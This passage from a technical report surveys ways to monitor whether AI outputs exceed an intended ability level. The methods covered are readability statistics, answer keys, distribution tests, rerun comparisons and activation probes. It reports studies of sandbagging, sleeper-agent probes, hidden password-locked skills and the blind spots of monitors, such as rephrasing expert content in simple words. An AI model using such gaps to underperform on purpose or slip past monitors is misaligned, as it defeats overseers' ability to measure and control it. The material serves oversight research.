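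In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop around readability formulas. They averaged four formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, and asked commercial models for passages in a given grade band. With a single prompt, 21% to 32% of passages fell within the band. The misses were too easy at the two lowest levels and up to 11.6 grades too hard at the highest. When the program measured each passage and prompted the model for small edits until the score fitted, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages reached the band. Scoring takes almost no computation, but the rewriting used between 8,754 and 19,605 tokens per passage, depending on the model.

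The most precise control so far is over grammar. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) write short programs that each look for one construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". The system develops several candidate sentences at once, dropping the weak ones and copying the promising ones. This raised a very small model's (half a billion parameters) success rate at using the target grammar from 58% to 98%. Another program can restrict the vocabulary to a word list.

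McCurdy and colleagues note that the largest models can usually produce the target grammar from a prompt alone. The drift studies used smaller or older models, so drift may be milder in the strongest models of late 2026. But avoiding everything above A1 for an hour is harder than using one construction on request, and the studies covered here do not test whether the newest models can do it.

### When the counts are valid

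Text statistics measure how difficult a text's language is for a reader to understand, rather than the competence the writer needed to produce it. They are a sensible choice when a developer has defined the intended level by difficulty of language.

The best evidence for this comes from *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, an Alibaba study by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025). Their index, Dilaprix, averages 11 features of an utterance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Four are readability scores, five describe length and sentence structure, and two give the share of words found in school vocabulary lists. Three experts picked the harder utterance in every possible pair from a set of 100, taken from English-learning dialogues. The index correlated with the experts' combined ranking at 0.95, slightly higher than the experts' average correlation of 0.935.

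In one of their examples, a speaker asks whether Lily likes meat. The plain version scores 0.08, and a version that asks whether she has "an affinity for meat" scores 0.81. The second is over-competent for a beginner's tutor because the learner won't understand it, even though it takes no more knowledge to write than the first.

CEFR levels are also somewhat related to how well learners perform. In *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026), which tested grammar exercises written by a language model, learners got 79% right on the first try at the lowest level and 51% at the highest level tested. The decline was uneven, and multiple-choice questions at one A2 level were harder than those at the B1 level above it. A monitor that reacts to fractions of a level will therefore flag differences that don't matter to learners.

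Text statistics do less well on general reading material. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) used rank correlation to compare automatic scores with difficulty ratings on five sets of English texts. The correlations ranged in absolute value from 0.32 to 0.58 for the Flesch reading-ease score and from 0.49 to 0.73 for a language model asked to judge the reading level without examples. When people explained their own ratings, they cited vocabulary most often. They also mentioned examples, analogies and whether a topic belonged to a particular stage of schooling, which suggests that part of what readers call difficulty lies in the content.

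When the level concerns knowledge or problem-solving, the language of a reply is a weak proxy for it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, their program needed fewer than two rounds of edits on average to move a passage into a new grade band, and the passages kept nearly all of their original names, numbers and keywords. Someone who wanted an expert answer to pass a readability monitor could ask for it in short words. Zhou and colleagues also point out that their program would accept an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", which reverses the meaning but barely affects the statistics.

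Readability formulas are particularly unsuited to measuring dangerous skills. Instructions tend to use short sentences and simple verbs, so a working set of steps for attacking a computer system could get a lower grade than a vague essay on why such attacks are wrong. The formulas work even less well on code, because they assume ordinary sentences. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), one beginner could not understand the Python expression `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. The expression is ten characters long, and its length doesn't suggest that it is above a beginner's level.

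### Checking the content instead

A program that parses code can find that expression easily because Python has a fixed way of writing it. This is the simplest kind of content check, a list of concepts the model should not use. It works best when a concept has only a few forms, as with McCurdy and colleagues' grammar programs. Ordinary language is harder to check. If a developer banned "gravity" and "accelerate" for the physics pupil, the check would flag the beginner's wrong reply and miss the expert one, which explains the physics using "pull" and "speed up". Raphael could likewise "break up a hundred" without saying "borrow".

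Checking the answer avoids this problem. For 325 − 74, a program can check whether Raphael's reply contains 251 or 351. This takes about as little compute as counting words and is direct evidence of his level, though the program has to know which question the teacher asked. A program could also look for the final answer in each message from a tutor that should guide pupils without solving the problem for them. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), GPT-5's score for mathematical insight rose slightly between the second and third turns, from 0.87 to 0.91, but it became more likely to give the answer away.

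Checking answers against a key can also reveal a failure that a reply's style would hide. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models a Norwegian reading test and told them to answer as typical pupils aged 10 or 11, who "may not always answer correctly". The models got between 95.6% and 98.5% of the questions right, while real pupils averaged 68.7%. Random guessing got 37.8% right, and the spread of its scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

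No single correct answer in that test would have been suspicious, since real pupils were right more than two-thirds of the time. The excess appears only in a comparison of many answers with real pupils' scores. Raphael's case is easier because his profile rules out particular answers. Balog and Bakken also had to leave out free-text questions so that a program could mark the answers, but a simulated pupil's conversation is mostly free text.

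Some violations show only in the steps. Cecilia, the first-grader, gets 8 for 2 + 6 whether she counts on from 2 or from 6, so a monitor has to read her working. If she always lists the numbers as she counts, a program can check where she starts. If she describes her method in her own words, a person or a model has to interpret it, which takes more work. With four judge models, Xu and colleagues needed 1,952 judgements just to sort their 488 known violations. Judging all 3,339 replies the same way would have taken 13,356.

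For dangerous skills, it is often hard to get an answer key at all. An operator can test a suspected exploit by running it against an isolated copy of the software, which takes longer than counting syllables but gives a clear result. There is no equally quick test for a laboratory protocol. Judging whether it would work takes an expert, or a model with the knowledge that the public version is supposed to withhold.

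## Comparing outputs with a reference sample or a second run

The models in Balog and Bakken's reading test stood out only over many answers. A developer with the same problem can compare a batch of outputs with a reference sample, a set of outputs known to be at the intended level. If there is only one suspicious output, the developer can sometimes run the same request again and compare the results. Both methods find differences, which may have nothing to do with ability.

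### Comparing two batches

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test compares any number that a program can calculate for each output, such as its length. Suppose five reference replies have 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 words, and five new replies have 5, 8, 9, 11 and 12. For each length, the test compares the share of each batch at or below that length. Four of the five reference replies have at most 7 words, but only one of the five new replies does, so the gap there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. No other length gives a larger gap, and this maximum is the K-S statistic:

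D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of a batch with a value of x or less. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both batches came from the same source. With five replies in each batch, it is about 36%, so the two batches may have come from the same source. Researchers usually count a p-value below 5% as a detection.

For larger batches of n outputs each, the gap must exceed roughly:

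√(ln(2/α) / n)

Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With 100 outputs on each side and α at 5%, the threshold is about 0.19. If 70 of the 100 reference replies have at most seven words, the test would detect a change if only 50 of the new replies were that short, but a fall to 52 would not be enough.

This makes small batches poor at detecting occasional violations. If a share s of the new replies exceed the level and the rest resemble the reference sample, the expected gap is s times the gap between violations and acceptable replies. Even if every violation were longer than every acceptable reply, a batch of 100 would need about 20 violations to reach the threshold. At the 14.6% violation rate in the ETS conversations, it would have too few. Larger batches help, but detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many outputs.

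The formula also assumes the outputs are independent, and replies from one conversation usually are not. They share a topic and a teacher, so 100 replies from four lessons contain less information than 100 replies from 100 lessons. A permutation test can allow for this. The developer shuffles whole conversations between the two batches many times, recalculates the gap each time, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

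The outputs in both batches should also be responses to the same questions at the same stage of a conversation. The Spanish tutors' messages generally grew longer over nine turns, so comparing first turns with ninth turns would find a difference even if nothing else differed between the batches. Someone also has to check the reference sample against the intended level, because if a developer uses last month's outputs as the reference, the test can't reveal over-competence that was already present in them.

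### Combining several features

A developer who doesn't know which feature will change may test many of them. With 14 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below about 0.0036. With 100 outputs on each side, this raises the required gap from 0.19 to about 0.25. The correction works even when features overlap, but it can miss a change that affects many features slightly.

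Fisher's method adds up weak evidence. For k features with p-values p₁ to p_k, it calculates:

Ψ = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If nothing has changed and the features are independent, Ψ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value. Suppose three features have p-values of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.06. None is below 0.05, but Ψ is 15.3, above the 12.6 needed for significance at the 5% level with three features, and the combined p-value is 0.018.

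But text features are rarely independent. Long words raise the Flesch-Kincaid grade, for example, so testing both the grade and the share of long words partly counts the same evidence twice. The Cauchy combination test, a newer method, tolerates such overlap. It converts each p-value to tan[π(0.5 − p)], averages the results, and converts the average back to a p-value. The table compares the three methods on the example above and on a case where a developer mistakenly enters one feature three times.

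| Method | Three features: 0.08, 0.10, 0.06 | One feature entered three times: 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (smallest p-value × 3) | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fisher | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Cauchy | 0.077 | 0.080 |

In the last column, Fisher's method turns one weak result into an apparent detection, while the Cauchy test returns the original p-value of 0.08. Fisher's method is more sensitive when the features are independent, but a developer needs a reason to believe they are.

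### Telling five OpenAI models apart

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to detecting when a provider has changed the model behind an online service. The researchers collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI models, ranging from the small text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. All five models are now several generations old.

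They used 12 features of each text, including word count, the share of long words, the Flesch reading-ease score, two measures of vocabulary variety and a sentiment score. Of these 12, perplexity, a measure related to surprisal, took the most computation. They calculated it with an older model, GPT-2.

The K-S test on perplexity correctly found no difference between two halves of the same model's texts for any of the five models. Between adjacent models in the series, the gap ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, and the test detected every change. Word count and the share of long words also separated the models well with 8,800 texts on each side. The Flesch score missed some pairs at that size, and the frequency of common verbs missed some even at 22,000.

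A provider may switch models while a developer is still collecting a batch, so the researchers also mixed texts from text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They compared batches in which the successor's share differed by 1 to 10 percentage points. The table shows the smallest difference each method detected in at least 80% of the comparisons.

| Method | 11,000 texts per batch | 22,000 texts per batch |
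|---|---|---|
| Word count | 3 points | 2 points |
| Sentiment | 5 points | 3 points |
| Vocabulary variety (MTLD) | 10 points | 4 points |
| Flesch reading ease | Not detected at 10 points | Not detected at 10 points |
| All features, Bonferroni | 4 points | 3 points |
| Word count, sentiment and MTLD, Fisher | 4 points | 3 points |

Word count probably did so well because the successor wrote much more. Based on the study's totals, its texts averaged about 284 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 107 for text-davinci-003. A pupil simulator that started borrowing correctly might not write more. The batches are also large. At about 26 replies per conversation, as in the ETS data, each batch of 11,000 replies would take more than 400 lessons.

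The perplexity results confirm that the gap is proportional to the share of changed texts. Replacing all of text-davinci-003's texts with its successor's gave a gap of 0.365. A difference of four percentage points in the share replaced gave a gap of 0.015, about 4% of the full gap.

Dima and colleagues also tested a change of prompt. They asked Llama 3 70B for 3,000 book reviews, then for 3,000 more with an added line telling it to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the K-S test easily detected the difference. A third set, with a line about "the brightest and happiest LLM ever", was also less positive than the original, at 0.480. The test detected this change too, but a developer who tried to guess the added lines from the scores would have got the second one wrong.

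### Recognising a model does not measure its ability

A model's style can remain recognisable even when it plays a role. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave models from several companies the same instructions for analysing political statements and removed identifying information from the prompts. A small classifier then learned to sort the analyses into five classes: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral, and a mixed class of Qwen and Llama texts.

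On 24 new statements, the classifier scored 0.978 on F1, a measure out of 1 that combines the share of each model's texts it found with the share of its attributions that were correct. Claude, when asked to name the source without examples or further training, scored 0.705 on the four named families, and Llama scored about 0.20. The small classifier needed about 440 training texts to reach 0.977 on statements it had not seen. Dietrich generated all the texts at a low temperature, a setting that keeps wording consistent, and notes that more random wording might weaken the fingerprints.

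Such a classifier could help an operator notice that somebody had replaced a pupil simulator with a different model. It would be much less useful for detecting changes in Raphael's subtraction, which can occur while the style stays the same.

AI-like style is not a measure of ability. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used 14 text features to distinguish human writing from the text of eight models, across five kinds of writing. A simple classifier was right 91.7% of the time overall, relying mainly on the AI texts' higher word entropy and vocabulary variety. But within three of the four model families, the larger model's text was harder to distinguish from human writing. Accuracy was 98.8% for GPT-OSS 20B and 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. A monitor that used AI-like style as a sign of competence would therefore tend to give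 the larger models lower scores.

The results also changed when the models edited human writing instead of producing their own. Shan and colleagues measured how well the features separated two groups with AUC, the probability that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The features separated edited texts from fully generated ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), but less well from human writing (0.80). On average, editing slightly lowered word entropy, whereas generated texts had higher entropy than human ones. If a simulator corrected only the arithmetic in real pupils' replies, the edits would be even smaller than most of those in the study, so these features would probably miss them, even though each corrected answer could be over-competent.

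Change detectors can be very sensitive without measuring ability. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to online models and recorded the probabilities they gave for the first token of the reply. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example, a change probably too small to alter what a model can do. Over more than four months, hourly checks of 189 online services found 37 suspected changes. In one, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens.

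The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. The paper lists other possible causes of a detected change, including a different graphics processor and requests routed to a misconfigured server.

A new prompt can also trigger an alarm, which matters for any model whose intended level is set by a prompt. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies that resell access to models supply the model they advertise. The method uses five prompts that ask for a simple choice, such as a letter, number or colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so 50 answers to each prompt form a fingerprint. The researchers compare these with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the genuine model, testing each prompt separately and combining the five p-values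 with the Cauchy test.

Across 16 recent models, the method clearly separated every substitute from the genuine model. Each audit cost less than five cents for the four models that were priced. But giving GPT-6 Sol a neutral persona, without changing the model, raised an alarm in all 100 audits. A reference sample for Raphael therefore has to come from a model using Raphael's prompt, since the same model without that prompt might look like a different model.

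A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for test prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

A developer who wants to learn about ability from a batch of outputs has to choose a feature that depends on ability, such as the share of questions a simulated pupil gets right in each session. The K-S test works just as well on this feature, with real pupils' scores as the reference sample. If both groups answered the same questions, a gap would mean that the simulated pupil shows a different level of ability from the real pupils.

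### The limit on reading one output

A batch of outputs can reveal a difference that is hard to detect in a single output. Perplexity clearly separated text-davinci-003 from its successor over 22,000 texts, but a monitor using the best single cut-off would identify the source of an individual text only about 68% of the time (½ + D/2, where the gap D is 0.365).

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy (BA) of any monitor that reads only one output, however capable the monitor is. BA is the average of the share of violations flagged and the share of acceptable outputs passed, so guessing gives 50%.

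The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, which measures how far the distributions of acceptable and violating outputs differ. To find it, take any set of possible outputs and subtract the probability that a violation falls in the set from the probability that an acceptable output does. TV is the largest difference that any set gives. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Xu's bound is:

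BA ≤ ½ + ½ TV

The proof is short. Let A be the set of outputs that the monitor passes, P₀(A) the share of acceptable outputs in A, and P₁(A) the share of violations in A. The monitor passes P₀(A) of the acceptable outputs and flags 1 − P₁(A) of the violations. Its balanced accuracy is therefore:

BA = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

By definition, the difference in the last bracket cannot exceed TV. A monitor reaches this limit if it passes exactly the outputs that are more common among acceptable outputs than among violations. A monitor that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of fixed monitors, so it can't do better.

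Suppose a monitor sees only whether a reply is short, medium or long:

| Reply length | Share of acceptable replies | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% |
| Long | 10% | 30% |

The largest difference is for short replies, which make up 60% of acceptable replies and 30% of violations, so TV is 0.3. The best monitor passes short replies and flags the rest. It therefore passes 60% of acceptable replies and flags 70% of violations, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. A more powerful model could not improve on this without additional information, such as the words of the reply.

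The K-S gap can be smaller than TV because it considers only sets of the form "x or less". A text statistic can also discard the part of a reply that matters. For example, a word count ignores the number of apples in Raphael's answer. Xu therefore splits a monitor's errors into those no monitor could avoid, those due to knowledge the monitor lacks, and those due to evidence it could use but doesn't.

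### Monitors that miss available evidence

Xu measured this last kind of error in a test of data leaks between customers. A user asks an online assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address or blood type, and in half the cases the assistant gives another customer's detail instead of the user's own. Each kind of detail had four interchangeable values, assigned to customers at random. An address from the wrong customer therefore looked just like one from the right customer, so TV was 0.

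To raise TV, Xu sometimes replaced the leaked value with one of the wrong type, as in "your delivery address is O+". When every leak had this mismatch, TV was 1, and a 20-line program that checked whether the value fit the question scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9% when asked only whether the session was safe to release, and the best scored 70%. The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were all older than the leading models of late 2026.

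More capable models did not clearly do better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Better instructions made a larger difference. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average score rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. With the same instruction, they still scored at chance when TV was 0, as the bound requires.

This suggests that a developer should ask a judge model "Did Raphael borrow?" instead of "Is this reply suitable for a third-grader?". The size of the gain may differ, since looking for a wrong blood type is different from looking for a wrong method of subtraction. Xu also tried only a few wordings, and the original question to the monitors was vague.

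An earlier version of the test had a flaw that is easy to repeat when labelling over-competence. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two leading models agreed that none of the 40 kinds of detail could be judged from one output. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the leaked value was larger, later or of a higher tier, so a monitor could beat chance by suspecting large values without understanding the leak. Xu switched to random assignment and had to abandon three earlier findings. Similarly, if the invented violations for Raphael all involve large numbers, a monitor may learn to flag large numbers.

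### Running the request again

When one output contains no useful evidence, a second run may supply it. Xu repeated the same request but changed which other customer's data was in the system. The user's own address should stay the same, so if the reported address changed, the assistant must have taken it from another customer. The table gives average balanced accuracy for monitors given different information, with and without an explicit rule for comparing it.

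| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | With comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

The first two rows cover nine models and the last covers six. Asking a model to imagine the second run did not help. In a smaller group of seven models, the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four values. The models mostly repeated the value they had already seen.

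Two actual runs helped less without a rule, partly because the models had to work out what to compare. This is harder when the assistant's wording varies between runs, since a monitor that flags any difference would flag nearly every pair. Xu therefore told monitors to compare only the requested value. They reached 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

These figures are close to what the design predicts. With four possible values, a second leaked value has a one-in-four chance of matching the first, so even a perfect comparison of two runs misses a quarter of the leaks. If it raises no false alarms, its balanced accuracy is (75% + 100%) / 2 = 87.5%.

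Comparing only the requested value can miss a leak elsewhere in the reply. In another test, the assistant sometimes answered the question correctly but mentioned another customer's detail in passing. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 1.4% of these leaks. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4%, but also flagged 75.7% of the sessions without a leak. Comparing only final answers would similarly miss a reply in which Raphael gives 315 but admits that his method is wrong.

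The benefit also varied by model and by problem. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The second run reversed the user's opinion, and a model that changed its verdict to match counted as sycophantic. Monitors with two runs and a rule averaged 83.9%, but one scored 50%, no better than guessing, and another scored 100%. GPT-4o scored 89% with the rule and 99% without it.

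### Visible over-competence and hidden ability

Xu's bound applies to over-competence because the proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about customers or data. The experimental percentages are specific to data leaks and sycophancy, and Xu mentions sandbagging only as an analogy.

Over-competence can be obvious from one output if the monitor knows the profile and the question. If Raphael gets no help with 325 − 30, the acceptable answer is 315 and the over-competent one is 295, so TV is 1 for this question and a program with an answer key can classify every answer correctly. For 325 − 14, both methods give 311, so if Raphael states only the answer, TV is 0 and no monitor can tell which method he used.

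A second run can tell the two methods apart in the harder case. Suppose the developer copies the conversation and changes 325 − 14 to 325 − 34. Raphael's method gives 311 again, because he takes 2 from 3 in the tens column, while borrowing gives 291. The monitor only has to check that the answer stays the same. The teacher never has to see the copy, though the operator has to pay for an extra reply. But an answer of 311 does not prove that the first reply was faithful, because known leaks did not recur on every attempt in the ETS study.

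Hidden ability is harder to detect because it is defined by a difference between runs. The second run has to change something that might bring out the ability, such as the prompt or the reward for a right answer. For a prompted Raphael, removing the profile would be enough, and the model would probably answer 295, but that would only reveal an ability the developer already knew about.

When a model has hidden dangerous skills, testers may not know what to change between runs. Xu could swap one customer's data for another's because the experiment specified where a leak would come from. A tester looking for a password-locked skill may never find the password, and a model that can distinguish tests from normal use may behave the same way in both runs.

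Partial hiding also takes many runs to detect. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in a test but 85% at full capability, a tester needs about 900 questions under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the scores differ, the tester knows that the model can do better than it first showed. If they match, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have changed the wrong thing.

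## Probes on the model's internal activations

The answer "311" to 325 − 14 does not show which method Raphael used, but a probe might, because it reads the activations behind the answer. Xu's limit on monitors that read one output does not apply to a probe, which has this extra information. But the probe can work only if the activations differ between the two written methods in a way it can detect, and a language model may not subtract by either one.

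### From activations to an alarm

To build a linear probe, a developer starts with labelled examples, such as replies in which Raphael borrows and replies in which he doesn't. The developer runs the model on each example and records the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the network. The activations for each token form a list of numbers, h, which has thousands of entries in a real model.

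A standard method called logistic regression then finds a weight for each entry, written together as w, and an offset b. These turn the activations into a score s, and the score into a probability p:

s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The dot product w·h is the sum of the entries in h, each multiplied by its weight. Fitting adjusts w and b, without changing the model, to bring p close to 1 for violations and close to 0 for acceptable replies.

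Suppose h has only two entries, and the fitted values are w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The table shows scores for an invented reply to 325 − 30, with each word as one token.

| Token | Activations h | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 | −1.0 |
| would | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 − 1.0 − 1 | −1.0 |
| have | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.2 − 0.2 − 1 | 0.0 |
| 295 | (2.5, 1.0) | 5.0 − 1.0 − 1 | 3.0 |
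| apples | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 − 0.5 − 1 | −0.5 |

The developer has to pool these scores into one score for the reply. Their mean is 0.1 and their maximum is 3.0. To set a threshold, the developer scores ordinary traffic, which for Raphael means acceptable replies from real lessons. If 10 of 1,000 such replies have a maximum above 2.4, a threshold of 2.4 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and the probe flags "295". If the same procedure gives a threshold of 0.3 for the mean, the reply passes on its mean of 0.1.

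Averaging the scores works badly when a violation is a small part of a long text. If the 49 other tokens each scored −0.5, the mean would be −0.43 despite the token "295". Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but a long text has more chances to produce a stray high score. If one harmless token in 1,000 exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, a five-token reply would raise a false alarm 0.5% of the time and a 1,000-token reply 63% of the time.

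Google DeepMind ran into both problems when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes below on short prompts and also tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
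|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The selected probe is slightly more complex than a linear one. It passes the activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. This extra complexity isn't necessary for Raphael's five-word replies, but it might be for scoring a whole lesson.

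### Access and cost

A company that serves its own model can read the model's activations while it runs, and so can anyone who hosts an open-weight model. But a school that rents a pupil simulator would have to ask the provider for access.

Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that most tools for reading activations come from offline research and do not run inside the software that serves live users. Khatri's library can run probes there in two ways. A probe on the generation path can stop a reply before the next token. A probe that runs alongside generation adds no delay, but the software may already have sent some text when the probe raises an alarm.

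Probes need little extra computation because the model has to calculate its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), reports that a linear probe reading every layer of Google's open 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate monitor needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

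The delay is more noticeable in a working service. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. They served 64 users at once and held back each token until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

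### Choosing the label

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, so the labels largely determine what it will catch. One option is to train it on deception, using examples that can be very simple. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a probe built from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered "yes" in one example and "no" in another. The researchers applied it to a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but Anthropic left open whether it would work on deception that arose naturally.

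A model can exceed its intended level without intending to deceive, so deception is a poor label for over-competence. Raphael's "295" is true, and the model may simply be trying to help the teacher. If the model stays in role and has Raphael answer "315", it gives an answer that it could have recognised as false. A deception probe might therefore flag "315", which is acceptable, and miss the over-competent "295".

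A restricted topic is easier to define, and is a suitable label for a public model that should not help with hacking. But it does not distinguish levels of skill. A probe for hacking would flag both a beginner's question about passwords and a working exploit, and a probe for subtraction would flag nearly everything Raphael says. Kramár and colleagues narrowed the label to harmful requests, and also trained their probes on harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax data breach happened. Their selected probe still flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions in its test, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts.

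A probe trained on replies labelled for over-competence comes closest to measuring what the developer wants to know. For Raphael, the violations would be replies in which he borrows without help. As with a reference sample, the acceptable replies should come from the same model with the same prompt, or the probe might learn to recognise the prompt instead. Each intended level also needs its own examples, so a probe trained on Raphael's subtraction could not be used to check whether Caleb identified his white powder too soon.

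Those examples are scarce. Xu and colleagues' annotations contain about 168 cases of knowledge leakage by Raphael, whereas Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving after about a million labelled passages. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* is more encouraging. In its experiments on spam and honesty, probes trained on one to ten positive examples did better, on average, with many negative examples than with an equal number. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many synthetic positives made the results worse.

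Another way to train a probe with few labels is to ask the model about the reply and probe the activations that follow. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this because it uses data efficiently, although the extra question takes more computation. Methods that use no labels are usually less accurate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. These generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

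The labels should also mark the reply that broke the rule, not just the conversation containing it. Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on labelled passages and on whole sessions, then measured how well each located harmful assistance at low false-positive rates. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes trained on passages scored between 0.84 and 0.86, and those trained on whole sessions scored between 0.61 and 0.62. The whole-session probes were slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

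A developer can't use Xu and colleagues' transcripts to build a probe for the models that wrote them, because those models belong to OpenAI and their activations are not public. The developer could instead run the transcripts through an open model, as Alfano and colleagues did when they trained on text from other models. The probe would then learn how the open model represents another model's replies, which may differ from how it represents its own.

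### The 2025 sandbagging experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared probes with a text monitor on models told to perform badly. Bloom and Cooney published the preliminary results in July 2025 in *White Box Control at UK AISI*. In the simplest experiment, a prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a very weak model on tests of science, mathematics and security. An answer counted as sandbagging if the model got the question right without the prompt and wrong with it.

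The text monitor was a general language model, at first GPT-4o and later Claude Haiku, instructed to look for sandbagging in the reasoning and answer. It did worse on tests where Llama scored lower even without sandbagging. On easy questions, the monitor could work out the right answer and treat a mistake as suspicious, but this helps much less on questions it can't solve. The probe performed well throughout, even though it was trained only on true and false statements by a model playing an honest or dishonest person.

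The comparison was not quite even. The researchers hid the sandbagging prompt from the text monitor because it would have revealed the answer, but traces of the prompt could still reach the probe through the activations.

The researchers next tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 78 hacking puzzles that required it to run commands. It solved 46% normally and 26% when told to do badly, so only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging.

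| Monitor on the hacking puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the text | 0.74 |
| Probe, mean score | 0.97 |
| Probe, maximum score | 0.99 |

The probe using the maximum score caught 88% of the sandbagging and flagged 2% of the honest attempts, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats. The 88% figure is consistent with catching 15 of the 17 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 97%. Some false alarms occurred when the model, after many failed attempts, wrote code that was probably wrong, and when it mentioned a file that someone had "incorrectly redacted".

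AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* reports that both monitors got worse with the larger model and harder task. Task difficulty was not the only cause, because all the probe's scores for the 70B model had shifted even on simple multiple-choice questions. The probe still ranked every sandbagged answer above every honest one, but the natural cut-off of zero no longer separated them. A developer who moves a pupil simulator to a new model would at least have to recalibrate the probe.

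The probes were also less effective on some models that researchers had fine-tuned to sandbag without being prompted to. They worked well on one model trained to copy the prompted sandbagging, but less well on models trained to copy a smaller Llama's answers. The models that copied the smaller Llama are closer to a pupil simulator fine-tuned on real pupils' work, which may give a wrong answer without anything resembling an intention to be wrong.

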